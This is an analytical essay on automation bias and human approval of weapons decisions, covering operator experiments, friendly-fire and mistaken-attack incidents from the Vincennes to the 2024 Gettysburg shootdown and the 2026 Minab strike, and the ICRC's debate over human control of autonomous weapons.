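Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to miss something because the software didn't flag it (an omission error), or to follow advice that other evidence shows to be wrong (a commission error).

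People also miss things when they are tired or bored, so an experiment has to separate the effect of the software from ordinary inattention. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a test that gave people exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. The comparison showed that people missed events because they had the aid, not because of a general tendency to complacency. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it made no error, so a navy that removed such software to avoid these omissions would lose that benefit too.

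The designers of the Tomahawk display examined the second kind of error before they built the full simulator. They gave 64 engineering students a printed chart of missiles and targets and asked them to choose the best missile for a new target. Each student did this once with the computer's recommendations marked on the chart and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top recommendation was wrong because the computer could not take into account a piece of intelligence.

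Students decided significantly faster with the computer's recommendations. Most of them chose correctly when the recommendation was right, but they made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong, even though they had intelligence that contradicted it. The designers then left recommendations out of the simulator. Software would still rule out missiles that couldn't reach the target, and the operator would choose among the rest.

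A similar division could work for attacks on ships. Software could discard every radar contact that is too small or too slow to be a warship, then show the rest without ranking them. The operator would have more work, but the approval would reflect more of the operator's own judgment. It would also take longer, which matters when several aircraft are on their way. In another Tomahawk planning task, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, although their overall approach didn't measurably change.

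Olsen and Goodrich found that too little trust reduced a robot's neglect time, because people who distrusted its intelligence stepped in sooner and set it more cautious goals. Ruff and colleagues found that trust declined as the number of aircraft grew when the automation was less reliable, but that trust improved when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions. A squadron that practises with its CCA software may therefore trust it for better reasons than one that only reads its test results.

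An operator who trusts the aircraft enough to stop checking on them can handle more of them, which raises fan-out, but is also more likely to let a wrong target through. Any claim about how many aircraft a pilot can direct should therefore include how many bad proposals the pilot caught.

Operators' impressions of their own performance can be misleading. In one experiment, people supervising a group of uncrewed vehicles rated their performance and confidence highest when they could adjust several of the planning software's goals at once. They also understood the situation better with this version, but their actual mission performance was not significantly different.

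Training only partly protects operators against automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that interfaces contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also finds that misunderstanding what a system can do is a significant cause of harm, and recommends standards for how well users must understand it. For a carrier aircraft, such a standard might require operators to know which kinds of ship its recognition software most often confuses.

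### Planning the flight deck

People also supervise many aircraft at once on a carrier's deck. When a catapult breaks or an aircraft returns with a fuel leak, experienced officers revise the schedule within minutes, and in 2013 they did so without computer help. *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested whether software could plan better.

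The researchers first consulted more than two dozen experienced Navy people, including former pilots and deck crew instructors. The Navy had never written down how its officers replan, but the answers were fairly consistent, and the team distilled them into nine rules of thumb. These included changing the schedule as little as possible, spreading work evenly across the deck and stopping everything if a person is in immediate danger. An aircraft leaking fuel should land early. One with a hydraulic fault should land late if it safely can, because it may block the landing area for the aircraft behind it.

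The competing planner was an optimisation program that assigned each task a starting time and searched for the schedule with the lowest total score. Each task's score was its finishing time multiplied by the aircraft's priority. An ordinary aircraft had priority 3 and one in trouble had priority 5, so delaying the aircraft in trouble by one minute added as much to the total as delaying an ordinary one by 100 seconds. The program also had to obey fixed limits, such as landing a leaking aircraft before its fuel ran out and never launching from two neighbouring catapults at once. It produced a schedule within half a second, with a total within about 2 percent of the lowest possible.

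Ryan and colleagues then ran three emergencies on a simulated deck:

- A catapult failed while 20 aircraft were waiting to launch.
- Two of 20 returning aircraft developed faults, one a fuel leak and the other a hydraulic failure.
- Two uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft had to launch while 18 aircraft were coming in to land, one of them leaking fuel.

They ran each emergency 30 times with the rules of thumb and 30 times with the program, plus 30 runs with no failure for comparison. Task times varied at random from run to run. The measures included total mission time, crew working time, time spent taxiing, time the landing area was occupied and the number of aircraft that ran low on fuel.

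The rules of thumb often outperformed the program, though they were also often more conservative. The program likely did worse because it planned with average times, while times on the simulated deck kept varying. It also did not account for the chance that a damaged aircraft would block the landing area. The rules of thumb allowed more margin for such problems. In the third emergency, for example, following them meant sending both reconnaissance aircraft to a single forward catapult, which took longer but kept the launches clear of the landing area.

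The same person operated both methods, so the experiment compared the officers' rules with an algorithm, not a group of officers with a computer. The Navy had published no detailed data on deck operations, so the team built the simulation from interviews, videos and visits. Navy staff judged it realistic. A faster or better-informed planner might well do better today than the one tested.

About a third of the simulated aircraft were uncrewed, and some of the rules may need to change for them. In the second emergency, crewed aircraft entered the landing pattern before uncrewed ones. This order makes sense if changing it would put a pilot at risk, but an uncrewed jet returning with unused weapons and little fuel could also endanger the people on deck.

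The planner lacked some of the knowledge that deck handlers have. In an example from MIT News, a handler might move a pilot with a history of shaky landings up the landing order to leave time for a second attempt. The designers therefore meant the software to offer suggestions that a person could accept or change. With an uncrewed aircraft, the handler would need different knowledge, perhaps that its latest software tends to abort landings in a crosswind.

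Software can learn some of this judgment from examples. Michini and How (2011), in *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations*, used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers experts' goals from their actions. The resulting plans matched the recorded expert demonstrations quite well. A planner trained this way might also learn the experts' caution, but it would have no demonstrations of how to handle emergencies the experts had never faced.

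### What short experiments with older software can't settle

None of the participants in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had operational drone experience, and the Tomahawk operators were using a control system too new to have experienced users. A Navy air vehicle operator would probably have months of training and know the aircraft's usual faults. This experience should shorten each interaction, but it might also make the operator quicker to accept a proposal that looks familiar.

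Participants also had little at stake. Cummings and Mitchell paid them $10 an hour and offered a $50 prize for the best performance. People may check a target more carefully when a mistake could sink a ferry, or less carefully under the stress of an attack on their own carrier. The laboratory results don't show which effect would be stronger.

Session length may matter more. Cummings and Mitchell ran their simulation several times faster than real time, so a strike lasting hours fitted into 30 minutes. This removed most of the quiet stretches, so the experiment mainly tested how people handled overload. A carrier aircraft might fly for two hours with nothing for its operator to do, then need a decision within a minute. In another simulation, with a long mission and little work, bored operators spent most of their time distracted. Those who paid more attention to the mission did better, especially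 at tracking targets.

Software has also improved a great deal since these experiments, which should lengthen neglect time. If an aircraft can fly alone for ten minutes instead of 90 seconds, and interaction and waiting still take 15 seconds each, the formula gives 21 aircraft instead of four. But better navigation does not shorten the time a person needs to judge an unclear picture of a ship.

More accurate software could make automation bias harder to study. Dunlap's operators stopped checking because the proposals were usually right. If newer software made one bad proposal in 200 and an operator saw 20 proposals per session, researchers would need about 500 sessions to observe responses to 50 bad proposals. They could plant errors more often to save time, but operators who met an error in every session would learn to look for them, unlike operators at sea, who would see errors far less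 often.

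## What accidents and mistaken attacks show about human approval

Bad approvals lowered the operator's score in those experiments, but in war they have killed people. Data tapes, witness statements and official investigations document the wartime cases. None of the cases here involved an autonomous carrier aircraft. In most of them, an air defence crew on a ship or on the ground fired at an aircraft that was no threat. But those crews worked much as the operator of an armed uncrewed jet might. Software tracked an object and sometimes labelled it, and a person had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

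### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's military also used, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

The USS Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the decision to fire from the Aegis data tapes. The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. The ship also had identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query and reads the automatic reply. About three minutes after the radar detection, the IFF operator briefly saw a signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters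 used, and announced an F-14. The equipment listened only at a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand to follow the airliner. That distance was still set to the airfield the airliner had left, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, had authority to fire in its defence. Rogers told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Nobody on the aircraft answered the warnings. At 20 miles the officer advising Rogers on air threats recommended firing, but Rogers held off because the ship had picked up no radar signals that would confirm an attack.

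Then a sailor began reporting, and eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. It was actually climbing, as the sailor's own console would have shown. The air defence adviser had the same reading on his console but passed on the report without looking. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large shared screens couldn't display altitude in real time. He fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away and he had less than a minute left to decide.

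Two Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the false reports: people who are already sure of what is happening may reject or misperceive information that doesn't fit. The tapes showed an airliner in its assigned airway, sending a civilian code and climbing throughout.

The officers who reviewed the investigation agreed that Rogers had decided reasonably on the information he was given, but disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The tapes don't show who was right, but Rogers had already held fire once because evidence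 was missing, so a correct altitude might well have delayed the shot again.

Crist sent a letter of censure to the air defence adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis had worked as designed and nobody had advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The recommended changes included better displays, so that a captain could see the vital data without looking back and forth between screens.

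Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, may have correctly judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. This is not an official source, but the official timeline confirms that the Sides had detected the airliner, at a range of about 32 miles.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

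On the night of March 22, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend when the aircraft's flight path matched a Patriot battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen indicated that such a missile was coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both men in the Tornado.

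The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query, most likely because its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. To the battery's crew, the lack of a reply would have seemed to confirm the computer's classification. But the computer's criteria already included the lack of a reply, so the crew had one piece of evidence where they may have thought they had two. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

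The RAF's board of inquiry listed several contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but the board thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The American inquiry concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" (US Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

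On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The decision to fire involved people at two Patriot batteries and a command centre, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the people at the other sites "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

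The official summary doesn't explain why the operators at all three posts were wrong. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, but the summary gives no details of that either. Central Command disciplined nobody. Without those details, we can't tell how much the software was to blame, but the extra checks plainly didn't help. Two batteries of the same type could make the same error about the same aircraft, and the command centre could then rely on their agreement.

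The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns. It found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and 41,000 coalition flights. It recommended more operator control and changes to the software, displays and training. The US Army reported in December 2004 that it had already changed some hardware, software and tactics. The psychologist John Hawley (2017) led the Army's effort to make operators more vigilant.

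### USS Gettysburg and the returning Super Hornets

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the carrier's jets were returning from strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who had responded with missiles and drones. The Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire.

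Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the cruiser's IFF equipment, which identifies friendly aircraft, had intermittent faults. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. Operators tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the ship's team then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

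The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and didn't know about the IFF fault. People on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. An unknown contact heading for the carrier therefore alarmed them much more than it should have.

The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The strike group's staff could have stopped the engagement under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act unless a superior overrules them. The superior is therefore on the loop, but supervises a ship's crew instead of software. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the group's battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes. That officer would have had to recognise the mistake and get an order through within about a minute of the first launch to prevent the second.

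The investigators judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. This is much harsher than the verdict on the Vincennes, partly because they applied a different standard. The 1988 reviewers asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had heard. The Gettysburg investigators compared the decision with all the information available to Hodges, and found that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in the ship's equipment and crew. If investigators applied this standard to the operator of an uncrewed jet, the operator might be held responsible for missing a warning that was in the system but not shown on the screen.

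U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and a lack of cohesion across the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, put more emphasis on software. His account, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, came out before the Navy released its findings and relies partly on unnamed sources. According to it, at least three people had correctly identified the jet, but none of them got this information to the captain in time. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from the jet earlier. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message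 got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced by radio that the jet was friendly, but didn't persist.

The Navy's later statements support part of this. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and that since the shooting the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

### A drone that did not turn back

On August 2, 2010, operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in Maryland, FlightGlobal reports. The software should then have returned the helicopter to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. The incident did not involve a mistaken human approval.

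The operators lost contact with the aircraft for about 20 minutes, according to *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010). They were still responsible for it but could not steer it until they switched to another ground control station. By then it had flown 23 miles. In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from Washington and that the Navy had told the aviation authorities whose aircraft it was. LexLeader's *Sea-Air-Space*, a local news report, adds that the Navy considered shooting it down.

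The Navy blamed a software fault and restricted Fire Scout flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes a software error combined with a user's action. This explanation is more worrying because testers may not think of every action a user might take. Both explanations are statements from the time, not the findings of a full inquiry like the one into the Vincennes.

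The Fire Scout did not carry out its order to return after a lost link, which is supposed to be the cautious choice. The Fire Scout was slow, but a jet cruising at 450 knots would cover 150 nautical miles in 20 minutes.

### Why returning aircraft are at risk

The Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the two Super Hornets were all returning from missions. A returning aircraft flies straight towards the people defending its base, and it descends, as a missile may. Its IFF or data link may have failed since take-off, and the defenders may have changed shifts or lost track of which aircraft are still out. White named American Patriot missiles among the main worries of flying over Iraq in a last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003).

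An uncrewed jet would have most of these problems and some of its own. If it has lost its link, it may come back early, unannounced and without the data exchange that would identify it. If the carrier has shut down its transmitters to hide, its crew can't question the aircraft by radio. One of the Super Hornet pilots saw the missile coming and accelerated away from it, but an uncrewed aircraft would need software to recognise an American missile as a threat. A captain who knows that nobody is aboard an unidentified jet may also be quicker to fire at it. This is right in that it puts the sailors' lives first, but the Navy could lose many aircraft.

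Refuelling aircraft face this risk as well as armed ones. The Super Hornet that the Gettysburg shot down was on a refuelling mission, the job that the MQ-25 will take over, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

In its inquiry into the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors, routes on which defenders expect friendly aircraft. These would suit uncrewed jets, which can follow a set route exactly. But an enemy who discovers a corridor can use it too. Crowe made this point about the Vincennes when he said that an attacker would probably prefer to be in a civilian airway if that confused the target. A corridor therefore has to change often, and an aircraft out of contact for two hours may not know the new one.

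The RAF's commander wanted every aircraft to pass an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. An uncrewed jet could send such a warning to its operator if the link was working. The operator would then have to tell the air defence ship's crew, who would have to tell the next shift.

Requiring an uncrewed jet without a working link to circle at a holding point 40 nautical miles from the carrier would give people more time. At 450 knots, the jet would be more than five minutes away. In five minutes, the Gettysburg's crew could have asked the Truman which aircraft had not landed. However, a jet that is low on fuel can't circle for long, and without a link it can't transmit a report that it is low.

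Even a correctly identified aircraft may be unable to land. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* reports that a Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS Simpson could not lock on to the automatic landing system. After several approaches, its operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and ditched it in the sea. The decision was sensible, and easier to make because nobody was aboard. The crew recovered the aircraft that night.

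### The school at Minab

The cases so far concern aircraft that defenders misidentified or that went astray. In strike targeting, the wrong target can be chosen before any aircraft takes off. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike that involved no autonomous carrier aircraft killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and commanders may have approved some targets well before the war.

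Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI for the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public had no official account of what the system displayed, who approved the strike or how much time that person had. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

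Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Both companies have an interest in the answer. Amodei's statement about human decisions could be true and still explain very little, because a person can give final approval to a target based on information that is years out of date.

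The three explanations in the press would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was old, the reviewer would have needed a recent picture. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time might have approved the target without one, because every document in the file would have described the same wrong building. If officers ignored warnings, the right information existed, and someone needed the power to stop the strike. If the cause was over-reliance on AI, more time or a different display might have helped. Only this third explanation resembles the automation bias seen in experiments.

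Early accounts of such events can also be badly wrong. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its airway. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these statements with the investigation's findings, which contradicted all three. Unnamed officials talking about Minab may be better informed than Crowe was in 1988, but nobody can check their statements until the Pentagon publishes its evidence.

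### What another approval would have caught

The table gives the likeliest way to have prevented each error.

| Case | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | Who could approve or stop it | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under a minute at the end | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code; briefly, a military code | The captain, with the task force commander's agreement | A look at the altitude on a console |
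| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | The battery crew | Waiting, or contact with other units |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Not reported | What operators at two batteries took for a missile | The command centre | Identification from a different kind of source |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not reported; about a minute between launches | An unknown contact, which the team took for a missile | The cruiser's captain; the strike group could overrule | Working IFF, or a call to the carrier |
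| Fire Scout, 2010 | About 20 minutes without control | A lost link | The operators, in name only | Return software that worked |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public | Not public | A person, according to Amodei | Newer intelligence or attention to warnings, if press reports are right |

The Fire Scout is the only clear case of a machine failing by itself. On the Vincennes, the system's information was mostly right, but the crew misread it or didn't look at it. In the Tornado shootdown, the software was wrong, and the crew had good reason to believe it because they had been trained to. On the Gettysburg, the equipment was faulty and the crew didn't know it. That is probably the worst combination, because they treated missing data as evidence.

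Adding an approver would have made little difference in several of these cases. The task force commander approved the Vincennes's plan to fire, but knew only what the ship had reported. Three posts agreed on the mistaken identification of White's jet. A second approver for the Minab target might have relied on the same old file. Another approver adds protection only if they have information the first person didn't have, or enough time to examine the information they share.

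Approval can also come too late to fix a problem that began years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns partly to how the armed services develop and buy software. It also covers the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. For a carrier-based CCA, the important mistake might be in the list of ships its software was trained to recognise, which is set long before an operator sees a picture.

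### Errors that automation prevented

A defender of automation could fairly object that in these cases people failed to use good machines. The Aegis tapes recorded Flight 655's altitude correctly. A program that compared the spoken reports with the radar data could have warned Rogers that they disagreed. No such warning existed, so this argument is about what software could do, but the program would not have been hard to write.

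Other evidence shows automation working. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower system that required operators to think about each shot might have missed some. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the Truman's group had also shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

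Some automatic checks are meant to stop people from firing. According to Eyer, a cruiser like the Gettysburg automatically queries a target's IFF before any missile launch and blocks the launch if a valid friendly reply comes back. This safeguard failed in December 2024 because the reply didn't get through. It may have prevented other mistakes, but nobody has published how many. It is better documented that the X-47B broke off a landing after a computer fault, though that involved flying, not weapons.

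These examples support automation that checks a person's decision, or that acts when there is no time for a person to decide. They give weaker support for letting software choose ships to attack, because an incoming ballistic missile is far easier to recognise than one ship among many. Even in the easier task, the Patriot software misidentified a Tornado as a missile.

### Accidents without a denominator

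Case reports can explain how an error happened, but they can't establish how often such errors happen. The Patriot error rate depends heavily on what the mistakes are compared with. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot missiles hit two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But if nine engagements were against real missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, then two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. A pilot planning a flight would want the first figure, while a crew looking at a missile symbol would be more interested in something like the second.

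Neither figure measures how well human approval worked. That depends on how many false alarms the crews rejected, which the Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't report. Human approval was valuable if the crews rejected 50 false alarms and accepted two, but close to a formality if they never rejected one.

Researchers who study accidents also start with the failures. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. These cases are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they exclude any operator who recognised an airliner on the screen and held fire. The third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg targeted and spared, is on the public record only because investigators were already looking into the other two.

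The Senate committee's proposed repository for failures and near misses would fill part of this gap. But to calculate how often people catch a machine's mistakes, the services would also have to record routine refusals, such as an operator rejecting a proposed target because the picture shows a fishing boat.

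## The arguments over how much human control is needed

Better records of refused targets would inform the debate over human control, but much of it is about when a person must judge an attack. Some people want a person to approve each attack as it happens. Others think a commander can make the necessary judgment hours earlier by giving orders and setting limits, and some of them add that this will be the only option against an enemy that is good at jamming communications.

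### Why a person should approve each attack

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave a demanding version of the first view in 2012, in a passage that Devitt (2023) quotes in *Meaningful Human Command*. He argued that the person who verifies the target and starts the attack must be trained and well informed, have enough time to deliberate, and answer for the result. On a carrier, an operator at an MD-5 station would study a recent picture of the target ship before authorising the attack. People defend this requirement on grounds of dignity, responsibility and legal judgment.

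The argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a template, without another person having considered whether they should. It is strongest against weapons that target individuals. It still applies at sea, because a frigate that recognition software treats as an object has perhaps 200 people aboard. But mines and torpedoes have killed ships' crews for more than a century without anyone looking at the victims, and an operator who approves an attack on a grey shape hasn't considered the sailors as individuals either.

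The argument from responsibility is that if an aircraft sinks a ferry that no person chose to attack, there may be nobody whom a court could fairly punish. Human Rights Watch has warned of gaps in accountability, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject this argument in *Meaningful Human Command*, a separate work with the same main title as Devitt's. They argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people make a chain of decisions before any such weapon is deployed.

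Devitt offers a way to test the two claims. People are morally responsible only if they were free to decide, knew the circumstances, could act on their intentions and could foresee the consequences. Suppose a commander sends an aircraft to hunt warships among 67 merchant ships, knowing that its software mistakes 2 percent of merchant ships for warships. If the aircraft attacks a ferry, the commander didn't choose that target, but could foresee that the aircraft would probably attack some civilian ship. If the testers had concealed the error rate, much of the blame would shift to them.

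Hepworth and colleagues are therefore right that somebody is usually responsible for something, but the commander is responsible for taking a risk, not for choosing the ferry as a target. War crimes law mainly covers people who intended to attack civilians, so a commander who took a bad risk might escape punishment.

Live approval doesn't guarantee responsibility either. Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-meaning soldier who takes the blame for a system that left them too little freedom, knowledge or ability to act. An example would be an operator who has four seconds to approve a target that software has already labelled. Such an approval may be worse than none, because it gives investigators an obvious person to blame and less reason to examine the software.

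A quick approval can still be a real judgment if the operator has already done the hard thinking. An operator who has followed one ship for 20 minutes may need only a few seconds to confirm that no other vessel has come close. Devitt points out that training can make habitual judgments faster, up to a point, but can't do the same for slow deliberation. Weighing the lives of a fishing crew against the value of sinking a destroyer takes deliberation, so an operator who first faces that question with ten seconds left can do little more than guess.

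### What the Red Cross asks for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is easy to assume that it also wants a person to approve every strike. Its legal paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), asks for something different. The argument has four steps:

1. The law of war places duties on people, so people must judge whether an attack is lawful.
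2. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, and probably won't know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
3. The user must therefore judge every possible strike before activating the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it will operate.
4. Nobody can do that unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user can't predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. It would also cap the duration, area and number of attacks, and exclude places where civilians or civilian objects are present. A person should be able to supervise and intervene as far as feasible, and otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. In an August advocacy paper, the ICRC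 (2026) said it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

The third step can be challenged because lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can assess it. The ICRC is assuming that a person must be able to assess the attack, which makes its reasoning slightly circular. But if the attack began only when the aircraft picked out a ship, nobody could assess it at that point.

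The paper doesn't cover weapons that use autonomy only to navigate or to lock on to a predefined target, so it probably doesn't cover an aircraft that attacks the one ship an operator selected. The ICRC and the Pentagon therefore make nearly the same initial distinction, but they disagree about what to allow once software selects the target.

The ICRC also argues that orders given before launch aren't sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The law may require a commander to choose another weapon that would let a person step in before the strike, if using it is feasible. A commander who could have sent an F-35 might have to explain sending an uncrewed jet that would be out of contact. Feasibility takes military considerations into account, so the danger to the F-35's pilot might be a good enough explanation.

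The ban on unpredictable weapons could restrict a carrier aircraft more than anything discussed above. The ICRC considers weapons that incorporate machine learning likely to be unpredictable, and the aircraft would almost certainly use machine learning to recognize ships. The paper's best arguments apply to software that keeps learning after launch, but it doesn't always distinguish this from software that engineers have frozen and tested.

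### Is the open sea a special case?

The ICRC's conditions are in some ways easiest to meet at sea, because warships are military by nature and their status rarely changes between launch and attack. In the paper's example, a weapon that recognises an enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets soldiers' utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

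But some civilians are still at sea. Suppose merchant ships are scattered at random, with one per 200 square nautical miles, as in the earlier flotilla example. To have a 90 percent chance of containing no merchant ship, a search area can be no larger than about 21 square nautical miles, a circle with a radius of 2.6 nautical miles. A warship traveling at 30 knots from the center could leave that circle in about five minutes. In emptier ocean, with one merchant ship per 5,000 square nautical miles, the radius rises to 13 nautical miles and the time to 26 minutes. A navy could therefore meet the condition in remote waters with a fresh position report, but hardly ever in a busy strait.

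Limiting the number of attacks would help less than one might expect. In the earlier example of imperfect recognition, the software listed about five ships as targets, including about 1.3 merchant ships. If the aircraft were limited to four attacks and picked targets from that list at random, it would hit about one merchant ship on average. A limit of one attack would cut that average to about 0.25.

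Enemy merchant ships become lawful targets through their conduct or cargo, so they aren't military by nature. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous aircraft could never select one as a target, even a tanker in a warship convoy. The military disadvantage seems modest, because an operator could still select the tanker and send the aircraft to attack it.

Neutral warships are a bigger problem. A neutral frigate is as military by nature as an enemy one, and several navies may operate the same exported class, so restricting the type of target does not establish whose ship it is. A person with separate intelligence would be especially hard to replace in these cases.

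The ICRC regards contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and a 1907 treaty required mines to become harmless after their users lost control of them, within one hour if the mines were unanchored. A one-hour limit would rule out many attacks by a jet that lost contact with its operators early in a two-hour flight. But an aircraft with a camera can often tell a warship from a liner, which a contact mine can't do, so the precedent is a better argument for some time limit than for a limit of one hour.

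### Judgment before launch

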